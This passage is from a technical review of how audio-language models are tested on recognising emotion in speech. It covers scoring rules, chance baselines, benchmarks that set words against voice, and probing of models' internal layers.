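Models don't always reply with only a number. Zhao and colleagues' software therefore takes the last number from 1 to 5 in the reply, because models may go through alternatives before they conclude. If there are no digits, it looks for a spelled-out number, then for the name of an emotion, and if it finds none of these, it marks the reply invalid. This method is sensible but can make mistakes. For example, it would record "3, because it sounds too calm for 1" as 1 instead of 3.

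Peng and Nuchged score replies more strictly. Their software accepts only replies that begin with a valid option and counts everything else, including refusals, as wrong. A strict rule is less likely to misread an answer than a lenient one, but it can penalise a model for sloppy formatting. Formatting made almost no difference in their tests. When they ignored the printed reply and took whichever of the four options had the highest internal score, each model's accuracy was practically unchanged.

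Longer replies may need a second language model to extract the label, such as the Qwen3 extractor in *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026). The extractor's mistakes then get mixed in with those of the model being tested. In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) avoided parsing by reading the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters. This gives every clip a valid answer and a measure of the model's confidence. However, for all six open models they tested, a fixed guess based on how common each emotion is predicted listeners' votes better than the model's probabilities did.

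Researchers also have to decide what to do with invalid replies. Zhang and colleagues count them as wrong, whereas Jing and Laban leave them out. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, Jing and Laban left out at most 1.5% of replies on eNTERFACE'05 but 14% to 16% on CMU-MOSEI. If 15% of replies are invalid and 60% of the rest are correct, the score is 60% when invalid replies are left out and 51% when they count as wrong. Leaving them out is reasonable when the connection to the server fails, but it inflates the score if the model mostly breaks format on hard clips.

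In a neuron study, switching off neurons might damage the model's ability to follow the instruction. If invalid replies count as wrong, this damage will look like a loss of emotion recognition. A researcher can check for this by comparing the share of invalid replies before and after switching off the neurons.

### Closed options and open descriptions

A model that chooses from a list of options can find the right answer by elimination. Constructionists raise the same objection to giving human listeners a list. An open question leaves no options to eliminate, but the researcher then has to decide whether the wording of the answer counts as correct.

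*Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) asked Gemini to label 535 clips of acted German speech from the EMO-DB collection, without a list of options to choose from. The paper accepted near-synonyms, such as annoyance for anger, but only 30% of the answers matched the reference labels, while Gemini's average stated confidence was 0.82. Gemini described disgusted voices as annoyed, contemptuous or resigned, and bored ones as neutral or factual. "Contemptuous" is a reasonable description of a disgusted voice, so the 30% score probably understates Gemini's performance. Still, its stated confidence is little help in deciding which answers to trust.

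In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged combined four shuffled lists with three prompts that asked the model to name the emotion. Those prompts also named the four possible answers (happy, sad, angry and neutral), so they helped the model as much as a list does. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested models on synthetic speech with neutral words and a mildly frustrated voice. With only "neutral" and "frustrated" to choose from, the models nearly always chose "neutral". With an open set of labels, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro still gave a non-neutral label to at most 2% of the clips.

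Researchers can also play two clips and ask the model to compare them. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), models did better when they had a reference clip than when they had to label a single utterance. But the models in Luo and colleagues' test picked the frustrated voice from a pair only 50% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

For diagnostic work, a closed list is still the better main format, because the researcher can't compare internal scores across clips when each answer uses different words.

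### Accuracy, recall and chance

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the model labels correctly. Recall is the share of clips of one emotion that the model labels correctly, such as the share of angry clips it labels angry. Unweighted average recall is the mean of the recalls for all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Some papers, including *VoxEmo*, call it "unweighted accuracy" and call ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy".

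Recall ignores false alarms. Precision covers them: of the clips the model called angry, how many were? The F1 score combines the two for one emotion, and macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores over all emotions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose half the clips in a test are neutral, and happiness, sadness and anger make up a sixth each. A model ignores the sound completely, answers "neutral" 80% of the time, and divides its other answers equally among the three emotions. It gets 80% of the neutral clips right and about 6.7% of each of the others. Its expected accuracy is

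0.5 × 0.8 + 3 × (0.167 × 0.067) ≈ 0.43

or 43%, which looks respectable with four options. Its unweighted average recall is (80 + 6.7 + 6.7 + 6.7) / 4 = 25%, exactly what blind guessing should give. That is no coincidence. If a model ignores the sound, its recall for each emotion equals the share of its answers that name that emotion. Those shares add up to 100%, so with *C* emotions their mean is always 1/*C*. Macro-F1 comes out at about 23% here, but it varies with the guesser's habits, which makes it less convenient as a test of whether the model does better than chance.

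The accuracy calculation above also works as a baseline for real models. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* reports it beside every score:

baseline = Σ *pᵢqᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and *qᵢ* is the share of clips with that label. It estimates how accurate the model would be if it kept its habits but its answers had nothing to do with the clips. In a balanced test, the baseline is 1/*C* whatever the habits are, and accuracy equals unweighted average recall.

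Accuracy alone can mislead on real recordings too. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on EmotionTalk, a Mandarin talk-show collection with seven emotions. Its accuracy was 17% with the plain prompt and 46% with a prompt that also asked for a transcript and a description of the sound, but unweighted average recall only rose from 27.9% to 28.2%. With the longer prompt, the model got more of the common emotions right and fewer of the rare ones, so it was hardly better at telling emotions apart.

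### Current scores

The scores below come from balanced tests of unmodified models. The first three rows are from Zhao and colleagues' neuron study, and the others are from the test in *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, August 2026).

| Model | Recordings | Options | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | IEMOCAP / MELD / MSP-Podcast | 5 | 64.6 / 57.4 / 47.9 | 20 |
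| Audio Flamingo 3 | IEMOCAP / MELD / MSP-Podcast | 5 | 59.5 / 49.4 / 51.9 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | IEMOCAP / MELD / MSP-Podcast | 5 | 48.4 / 45.3 / 44.9 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VocalAffectBench | 7 | 44.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | VocalAffectBench | 7 | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| gpt-realtime-2 | VocalAffectBench | 7 | 27.9 | 14.3 |

Even the first three rows don't all use the same emotions, since IEMOCAP has frustration where the other two collections have surprise. The choice of emotions can affect scores a lot, as can other details of a test. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on five emotions from MSP-Podcast and got 36.9%, eight points lower. Its test included fear instead of surprise and used letters rather than numbers. In the same test, Gemma-4-12B scored 35.9% and MiniCPM-o-4.5 scored 27.5%.

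VocalAffectBench has only 40 clips per emotion, so Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 50%. Speakers read each script in three different emotions, and Debaupte and colleagues kept only clips in which a reviewer judged that the delivery matched the assigned emotion. Across six systems, "neutral" made up 45% of all answers, although only a seventh of the clips were neutral, so recall for neutral was high (76%) and precision was low (24%). The systems rarely answered "fearful" but were usually right when they did, giving fear 15% recall and 78% precision.

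Models' scores also depend on how intense the emotion is. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues played strongly angry RAVDESS clips to eight models that had to choose between "neutral" and "frustrated". Seven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose "frustrated" for 73% to 100% of these clips and never chose it for neutral ones. When the voices were only mildly frustrated and the words were neutral, no model chose "frustrated" more than 3.1% of the time. Ten human listeners classified excerpts from such clips correctly 65% of the time, while the models stayed at chance.

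Scores vary as much between collections as between models. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) reports that a single trained model scored 63% on IEMOCAP, 75% on CREMA-D, 95% on ESD and 100% on TESS, which has only two speakers. In Peng and Nuchged's four-emotion tests, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 91% on CREMA-D but 57% on VESUS. Kimi-Audio, the best of the three models on IEMOCAP, scored only 40% on CREMA-D, even with fewer options, possibly because the words in IEMOCAP often convey the emotion, unlike those in CREMA-D.

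Training on MSP-Podcast helps a model recognize emotion in the collection's speech, but the task remains hard. Bellver-Soler and colleagues used all eight of its emotions and got a macro-F1 of 31% from the best of their six open models and 40% from a conventional classifier trained on the collection. Listener disagreement must account for some of the remaining error.

### How many correct answers are guesses

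Low scores are a particular problem for studies that record a model's internal activity only when it answers correctly, as both neuron studies do. They do this to exclude failures, but correct answers can include lucky guesses, where the model has not recognized the emotion.

A simple model gives an idea of the scale. Assume that the language model either knows the emotion, for a share *k* of the clips, or guesses evenly among *C* options. Its recall *R* is then

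*R* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *C*

MiniCPM-o-4.5 had a recall of 27.5% with five options, which gives *k* = (0.275 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 9%. Out of 100 clips, it recognizes the emotion in about 9 and guesses on the other 91, getting about 18 of those right. So about two thirds of its 27 correct answers are guesses. The score comes from 750 clips, and sampling error alone could put that share anywhere from 56% to 78%.

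The problem shrinks quickly as scores rise. The same calculation gives 43% for Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 36.9%, 31% for its 44.9% in the earlier study, and 14% for Kimi-Audio's 64.6% on IEMOCAP. These figures are rough because the calculation doesn't account for partial knowledge, as when a model narrows the choice to anger or fear and then picks at random.

The model is also unlikely to guess each emotion equally often. Suppose it knows 9% of the clips, as before, but now guesses "neutral" 60% of the time and each of the other four emotions 10% of the time. Its average recall is still 27.5%, but 85% of its correct answers on neutral clips are now guesses, compared with about half for each other emotion. Researchers who then pick out neurons for "neutral" would be relying mostly on runs in which the model did not recognise the emotion.

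A lucky guess on an angry clip still has some use, since some of the model's activity may respond to the angry voice, but it can't show how the model gets from that voice to the right answer. Including many such runs blurs the differences between emotions, which makes it easier for neurons to stand out by chance.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about each clip several times with the options in different orders, and keeping only the clips that the model always gets right. With three orders and five options, a model that guesses evenly among the options would pass only one clip in 125. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, this would cut the share of kept clips that are guesses from two thirds to about 7%, but it would keep only roughly 10 clips in every 100 instead of 27. It wouldn't help with neutral clips if the model answers "neutral" whenever it is unsure, because the model would then be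 right in every order. For those clips, researchers would first have to correct the model's preference for the word, as Peng and Nuchged did.

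## Testing whether the model uses the words or the voice

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a model's answer comes from the words or the voice. They can keep the words neutral and vary the voice, as in CREMA-D. A model that used only the words would answer "neutral" every time. They can choose recordings in which the words and the voice agree, and compare the model's score on the recordings with its score on the transcripts. They can make the two conflict, for example by having a sad voice say "I'm so happy", so that "happy" matches the words and "sad" matches the voice. Or they can use sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

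### All four designs in one benchmark

LISTEN, the benchmark in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions covering four kinds of clip. Sentences with neutral wording come from CREMA-D, ESD, RAVDESS and two smaller collections. Clips in which the words and the voice express the same emotion come from IEMOCAP, MELD, MSP-Podcast and others. Clips in which they conflict are sarcastic lines from television shows, taken from MUStARD++. Wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs, come from IEMOCAP. Except for the wordless sounds, the questions come in three versions: transcript only, recording only, and both together.

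The table gives accuracy from the recording alone. The number in brackets is the baseline from the previous section, which estimates how often a model would be right if it gave the same mix of answers regardless of the clips. The last row gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Model | Neutral words | Agreement | Conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
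| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Most common label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

When the words were neutral, four of the five models clearly beat both baselines, so they used the voice to some extent. They still answered "neutral" far too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 40% of the angry clips angry and 43% neutral.

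Adding a written transcript made this much worse for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry clips it labelled angry fell from 38% to 11%. The transcript contained only words already in the recording, so this is good evidence that written words can pull the answer away from the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved to 41.7% when it also got the transcript.

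LISTEN describes the overall pattern as "lexical dominance", meaning that models follow the words rather than the voice. That could explain the "neutral" answers, but a model may also fall back on "neutral" when it can't make out the emotion in a voice, whatever the words are. The results for wordless sounds suggest that this happens too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" for most kinds of laugh and sigh.

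The scores on wordless sounds are low, partly because of how the questions are written. One question asks about the emotional tone of the statement's "literal meaning", but the clip contains only laughter. The model answered "happiness", and LISTEN counted this as wrong because the label was "excitement".

When the words and the voice agreed, the recording helped little. Compared with the transcript alone, it raised Baichuan's accuracy by 5 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6, with the other three models in between. "Agreed" is a loose description, because LISTEN checked for agreement using information about each collection as a whole. MELD, for example, has many lines whose words reveal little about the emotion.

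### Why sarcasm doesn't isolate the voice

In the conflict condition, all five models scored below 39.0%, the score for always choosing the most common label. But the condition has only 381 questions across all three versions, so a score of 37% or 38% isn't reliably worse than 39%. The models also beat their own baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20 points, so their answers did depend on the clips. They chose "ridicule" and "frustration" for many of the sarcastic lines, and failed to separate these from anger, disgust and sadness.

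It is also doubtful that these clips test the voice. One begins "You're right, the party's fantastic. Please, tell me more," and the speaker adds that hearing about it never gets old. LISTEN labels the words "excitement" and the voice "anger", but a reader can tell from the words alone that the speaker is fed up. A model could therefore recognise the sarcasm from the exaggerated wording without using the voice. In other cases the voice may not carry the sarcasm at all, because people can speak flatly and rely on the situation to make the point. As with MELD, the labels may also partly reflect what was visible in the video.

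Sarcasm is a reasonable test of whether a model can combine words, voice and general knowledge. To find out whether the model follows the words or the voice, researchers need sentences that plainly express one emotion and give no hint that the speaker means the opposite.

### Every sentence in every voice

Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, used synthetic speech to make clips in which the words and the voice can express different emotions. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Some of the emotional sentences name the emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), and others only imply it ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night"). Three speech synthesisers read every sentence in four emotional voices, copying the style from recordings in ESD. The resulting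 dataset, EMIS, has 104 × 4 × 3 = 1,248 clips.

Each clip has a voice label and a word label. Suppose a model always answers with the emotion of the words. Each synthesiser produces four clips of a sentence, and the model gives all four the same answer. That answer matches the voice in one of them, so the model scores 25% on the voice labels and 100% on the word labels. A model that always followed the voice would score 100% on the voice labels and 25% on the word labels. A model that guessed without regard to the clip would also average 25% on the voice labels, so researchers need both scores to distinguish guessing from following the words.

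The previous section's formula for lucky guesses also gives a rough estimate of how often a model used the voice. With four options, a model with a voice score of *V* used the voice on about a fraction *v* = (*V* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the clips.

The table gives the results for F5-TTS, the synthesiser whose emotions listeners recognised most often. Each cell gives the voice score, then the word score. The last row gives the scores for a conventional emotion classifier that Corrêa and colleagues trained on ESD for comparison.

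| Model | Words name the emotion | Words imply the emotion | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 25.6 / 95.5 | 25.0 / 89.7 | 29.8 / 10.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.2 / 98.7 | 31.4 / 82.6 | 38.4 / 86.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.2 / 98.7 | 29.4 / 75.6 | 26.9 / 9.6 |
| SALMONN | 26.9 / 80.9 | 33.3 / 23.7 | 26.9 / 92.3 |
| Emotion classifier | 48.0 / 31.4 | 46.1 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 8.6 |

When the words named the emotion, the models' answers almost matched the pattern expected from following only the words, although the prompt told them to use only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. Even the highest voice score with any synthesiser, 28.9%, corresponds to using the voice in about 5% of clips. Jing and Laban cite a similar result by Jayadev Billa, in which models favoured the text even when told to trust the voice.

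The models differ more in the other columns. SALMONN mostly stopped following the words when they only implied the emotion, but its voice score hardly rose, so it seems to have missed the emotion in both the words and the voice. On neutral sentences, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio rarely answered "neutral", and their voice scores were still poor.

Out of every 100 clips of neutral sentences, Audio Flamingo 3 answered "neutral" for 86.5 and got 38.4 right overall. Only 25 of the voices were neutral, so at least 13.4 of the correct answers must come from the 13.5 clips that it gave another label. The model was therefore almost always right when it named an emotion other than neutral. It evidently picked up emotion in some of the voices, but it answered "neutral" for most of the emotional ones.

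### How clear the synthetic voices were

These voice scores depend on the synthetic voices conveying the intended emotions, which they do only partly. Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify the emotion in a sample of the clips. The listeners chose the intended emotion 62.0% of the time for F5-TTS, 58.1% for CosyVoice2 and 39.4% for StyleTTS2, compared with 70.8% for real recordings.

If the same formula applies to the listeners, 62% means they recognised the voice's emotion in about half the clips, and 39% means they recognised it in about one in five. The StyleTTS2 clips are therefore a weak test. Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words in every StyleTTS2 clip that named an emotion, but this is less remarkable because the voices were so unclear.

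With the other two synthesisers, the models' voice scores on these sentences were still only 26% to 29%, while listeners got about 60% across the whole sample. The classifier's scores of around 50% also show that the sound contained usable information, although the classifier had an advantage because the synthesisers imitated voices from ESD. These results therefore still support the conclusion that the four models mostly followed the words. But EMIS doesn't establish how differently people would behave, because Corrêa and colleagues report how often listeners chose the voice's emotion but not how often they chose the words' emotion.

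### Speakers who misdescribe their own voices

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) extended the conflict design beyond emotion. In its benchmark, VoxParadox, speakers make false claims about their own voices. For example, an elderly-sounding speaker says "I am a child", and the model must say how old the speaker sounds. The 2,000 synthetic clips cover ten tasks, including gender, pitch and speaking rate, with 200 clips for emotion. Each emotion clip pairs happy words with a sad voice, angry words with a neutral voice, or the reverse of one of these.

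Pang and colleagues report that, on average, the twelve models chose the answer that matched the voice for 15% of the questions and the one that matched the words for 64%. GPT-4o Audio followed the words most often (82%), then Qwen3-Omni (81%). Audio Flamingo 2 followed the voice most often (31%) and the words only 30% of the time, possibly because its encoder was trained to match sounds with written descriptions, while most of the others use encoders trained for transcription. A low word score isn't always a good sign, since SALMONN scored only 22% mainly because many of its replies contained no valid answer.

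The averages hide large differences between models on emotion. Audio Flamingo 3 matched the voice in 24.5% of the emotion clips, Qwen2-Audio in 14%, and Kimi-Audio in 79%. Kimi-Audio is therefore an exception to the claim that audio-language models can't recognize emotion from the voice when the words contradict it. Its low score on CREMA-D, mentioned in the previous section, must have a cause other than a general reliance on words.

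People found the emotion clips hard too. When asked about the voice, they gave the intended emotion 61% of the time, compared with 81% accuracy across all ten tasks. When asked what the words claimed, they were right 96% of the time. The 61% is rough because this check included only 20 emotion clips, but it is a fairer standard for the models' emotion scores than the 81%.

Another test was to play the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps some features of the voice, such as its pitch range and loudness. Audio Flamingo 3's average voice score rose from 17% to 39%, and its word score fell from 69% to 29%. Since reversal also distorts the voice, the improvement in the voice score almost certainly came from removing the words.

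Pang and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the activity in Audio Flamingo 3's layers, and these were far more accurate than the model on every task. For pitch, loudness and speed, classifiers trained on the encoder's middle layers did better than those trained on its last layer, and accuracy often dropped again where the vectors enter the decoder. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model loses some information about the voice as it processes the audio and fails to use some of what remains.

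This analysis has a flaw for the emotion clips. Happy words always go with a sad voice and sad words with a happy one, and angry and neutral are paired in the same way. A classifier could therefore learn to label happy words "sad" and get every clip right without any information about the voice. The same applies to gender. The classifiers also did better than the model's answers on VoxCeleb2, a collection of natural speech without these contradictions. The gap is therefore probably real, but the classifier scores for emotion on VoxParadox are poor evidence for it.

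### Training the model to use the voice

Pang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Audio Flamingo 3 normally passes only the last encoder layer to the decoder. They added a component that also takes four earlier layers, gives each layer a weight based on the wording of the question, and passes on the weighted sum:

*Z* = Σ *αₗZₗ*

Here *Zₗ* is the output of layer *l* after projection into the decoder's space, and the weights *αₗ* add up to 1. The middle layers can then get more weight when the question is about pitch. The second part is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. None of the training used VoxParadox clips.

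Audio Flamingo 3's voice score on the emotion clips rose from 24.5% to 65.5% with fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the extra layers, but only to 37.5% without the extra layers. Across all tasks, the model's agreement with the words fell from 68.5% to 22.6%. It also improved from 38% to 55% on the questions about voices in MMSU, a benchmark without planted contradictions, so it hadn't merely learned to discount speakers' words.

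The same treatment raised Qwen2-Audio's score on the emotion clips from 14% to 77.5%, above the listeners' 61%. The model may have learned cues that are consistent in synthetic speech but that people don't rely on. It probably didn't become better than people at understanding emotional voices in general.

Attempts to fix the problem without training the models have been less successful. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), which uses 3,594 test items covering emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm, reports that strengthening the audio signal inside the models did not restore answers based on the voice.

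### Conflict in ordinary recordings

In everyday speech, the words and the voice usually conflict by degrees. Jing and Laban measure this with a continuous score. They look up the words of a transcript in a list that gives each word's valence, arousal and dominance, and average the values. A separate speech model estimates the same three qualities from the sound. Both sets of values run from −1 to 1, and the distance between them is

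*d* = √((*v*ₜ − *v*ₐ)² + (*a*ₜ − *a*ₐ)² + (*d*ₜ − *d*ₐ)²)

where *v*, *a* and *d* inside the root are valence, arousal and dominance, and the subscripts t and a mean text and audio. If the words score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the voice scores −0.4, 0.4 and 0, the distance is about 1.04, almost all of it from valence.

Jing and Laban then assume that the distances come from two overlapping bell curves, one for clips in which the words and voice roughly agree and one, with a larger average distance, for clips in which they conflict. The incongruence score is the probability that a clip belongs to the second group:

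*p* = π₂N(*d*; μ₂, σ₂²) / [π₁N(*d*; μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂N(*d*; μ₂, σ₂²)]

N is the height at distance *d* of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of clips in the two groups. To check the score, two people judged whether the words and voice conflicted in 180 clips from eNTERFACE'05. Their judgements tracked the score fairly well (rank correlation 0.65), although the two people agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46).

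The main analysis tests whether OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 makes more mistakes on clips with a higher score, controlling for the correct emotion, the length of the clip and how typical the clip is of its emotion. The results are odds ratios, which show how much the odds of an error are multiplied when the score rises by one standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that errors are more likely at higher scores.

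| Collection | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 | 1.20 |

These effects are small. On MELD, the model was wrong about 42% of the time with the plain prompt. An odds ratio of 1.15 would raise that to about 45%.

Jing and Laban argue that the errors come from difficulty combining two sources that disagree. This is plausible on eNTERFACE'05, where conflict was associated with more errors only when the model received the recording. On CMU-MOSEI, the effect was just as large when the model read only the transcript, so the voice can't have caused the errors in that condition. Clips with high conflict scores may have unusual wording instead. The CMU-MOSEI effect also nearly disappeared when Jing and Laban counted invalid replies as errors. On MELD, adding the recording made no statistically clear difference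 to the effect.

They also point out that classifiers trained on the valence, arousal and dominance values did better on clips with more conflict, so conflict doesn't make every system worse. But the sentences in eNTERFACE'05 recur, so a trained classifier can learn to recognise them from their values. The language model has no opportunity to do this.

The score's advantage is that it works on ordinary recordings, without synthetic voices or contrived sentences. It can identify clips that deserve separate analysis, but it can't establish whether a model followed the words or the voice. The separate voice and word labels in EMIS are much more useful for that.

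### How much the recording adds

In November 2026, Peng and Nuchged published a broader test with a third researcher. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, compared 19 open models with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13,707 questions from six existing benchmarks. They used two measures of how much a model gains from the original recording:

*S* = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with a synthetic reading of its transcript

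*H* = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with the transcript alone

A model that used only the words would score about the same on a recording of a furious speaker as on a calm synthetic reading of the same sentence, so *S* would be close to zero. *S* may partly reflect how well the model copes with synthetic speech, and *H* may partly reflect how well it handles text and audio together. If both are large, neither of these effects can easily explain the result.

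The table gives results for 30 tasks about the recording as a whole, including the speaker's emotion, age, gender and accent, and background noise.

| Model | Accuracy with recording (%) | *S* (points) | *H* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.9 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
| Mean of 19 open models | 46.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
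| Gemma-4 12B | 34.7 | −0.4 | 5.2 |

Gemini gained almost three times as much from the recordings as the average open model. Gemma-4 12B, also from Google, did no better with the original recordings than with the synthetic readings. On MMSU's emotion questions, Gemma got 14.6% right, compared with 57.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The gains in the table cover all 30 tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of Gemini's advantage applies to emotion.

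Peng and colleagues found that they could read much of the missing information from the early decoder layers of Gemma and Qwen2.5-Omni, so they trained small additions to some of those layers to make better use of it. On IEMOCAP's emotion questions, Gemma rose from 11.8% to 38.9% and Qwen2.5-Omni from 47.8% to 57.0%. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other kinds of question. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks in a format not used in training, Gemma lost 4 points on average and Qwen2.5-Omni gained 4.

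### Which findings hold for current models

The evidence that models follow the words when the words and the voice directly conflict comes from older systems. Neither EMIS nor VoxParadox includes a model released in 2026, and the newest models in LISTEN are Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni. Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gains from the original recording make it doubtful that the best commercial models still mostly ignore the voice. But those gains don't show what such a model does when a sad voice says "I'm so happy", because few of the benchmark questions contain such a conflict.

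The older finding about neutral words still holds for subtle emotion. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the models that missed mild frustration in the test by Luo and colleagues. Many open models also still gain little from the recording, but they differ too much to support the general claim that audio-language models "transcribe" instead of listening.

The older models still matter because researchers have studied their internals most closely. For example, the emotion neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified come from three of these models and may respond partly to emotional words. When the words in EMIS named the emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 followed them almost completely, and Qwen2.5-Omni chose the answer that matched the words for 75% of the VoxParadox questions. In these two models, a neuron active for "anger" could well be responding to angry words. Kimi-Audio scored 79% on the VoxParadox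 emotion clips, so it is the best of the three to search for neurons that respond to the voice.

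## Reading emotion from the model's internal layers

When a model follows the words but misses the emotion in the voice, its layers may still carry information about the voice. Researchers usually look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

### Training a probe

A researcher runs the angry recording of "It's eleven o'clock" through the model once and saves the vectors from every layer. Each layer produces a sequence of vectors, which the researcher averages over time to get one vector per layer. Averaging makes clips of different lengths comparable, but it discards the order of events, which may matter for a sound such as laughter.

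After doing the same for thousands of labelled clips, the researcher fits a separate classifier for each layer. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives every emotion *i* a score

*sᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*

where *h* is the averaged vector, *wᵢ* is a list of weights and *bᵢ* is a constant. The classifier predicts the emotion with the highest score.

A probe that assigns one of seven labels to a vector of 1,280 numbers has almost 9,000 adjustable values. Koduru and colleagues used roughly 10,600 Expresso clips, so their probes could have memorised many of the training clips. They tested on unseen speakers by training on three of Expresso's four speakers and testing on the fourth, repeating this until each speaker had been held out.

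### Three controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure inflates scores, perhaps because one label is very common or because the researcher picked the best of 60 layers on the test clips.

A second control is to probe an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still preserves some information about a recording's loudness and pitch, so a probe can beat chance on it. For three of the models Peng and Nuchged tested, emotion probes scored 28 to 35 points higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. Subtracting these gaps from the trained networks' scores shows that the untrained networks scored at least 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Without this control, a researcher could credit the model's training with information that was already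 easy to read from the sound.

The third control checks whether the probe is so flexible that it could learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a text model to identify parts of speech. They then made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. They define

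selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model, because the network did nearly as well on arbitrary labels. A researcher could build a control task for emotional speech by giving each sentence a random emotion and keeping that label in every recording of the sentence.

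*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity this way. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. The score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe, which makes selectivity hard to compare between models.

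Koduru and colleagues report none of these three controls. They tried a more flexible probe, a network with 256 hidden units, at 19 layers. It never beat the linear probe by more than 0.4 points, so the linear probes probably didn't miss much. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the linear probes' accuracy comes from simple acoustic differences, but probes on the first encoder layer already identified the style 47% to 55% of the time, which suggests that a good part of it does.

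Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe on Whisper's last encoder layer identifies the speaking style of 82% of the clips, although Whisper only has to transcribe the words.

### Centred kernel alignment

Koduru and colleagues also measured how similarly a layer represents two speaking styles. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers and networks. Let each row of a matrix *X* be the averaged vector for a happy reading of a sentence, and let the same row of *Y* be the vector for the same speaker's sad reading of it. After subtracting the mean from each column,

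CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the sentences have the same positions relative to each other in both styles, even if one set is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

Two styles can have a CKA of 1 and still be easy for a probe to separate. Suppose a layer represents three happy readings as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the sad readings of the same sentences as (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5). The second number identifies the style. But CKA first subtracts each column's mean, which turns both sets into (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so their CKA is 1. Used this way, CKA ignores any difference that is the same for every sentence, which is the kind a linear probe finds most easily.

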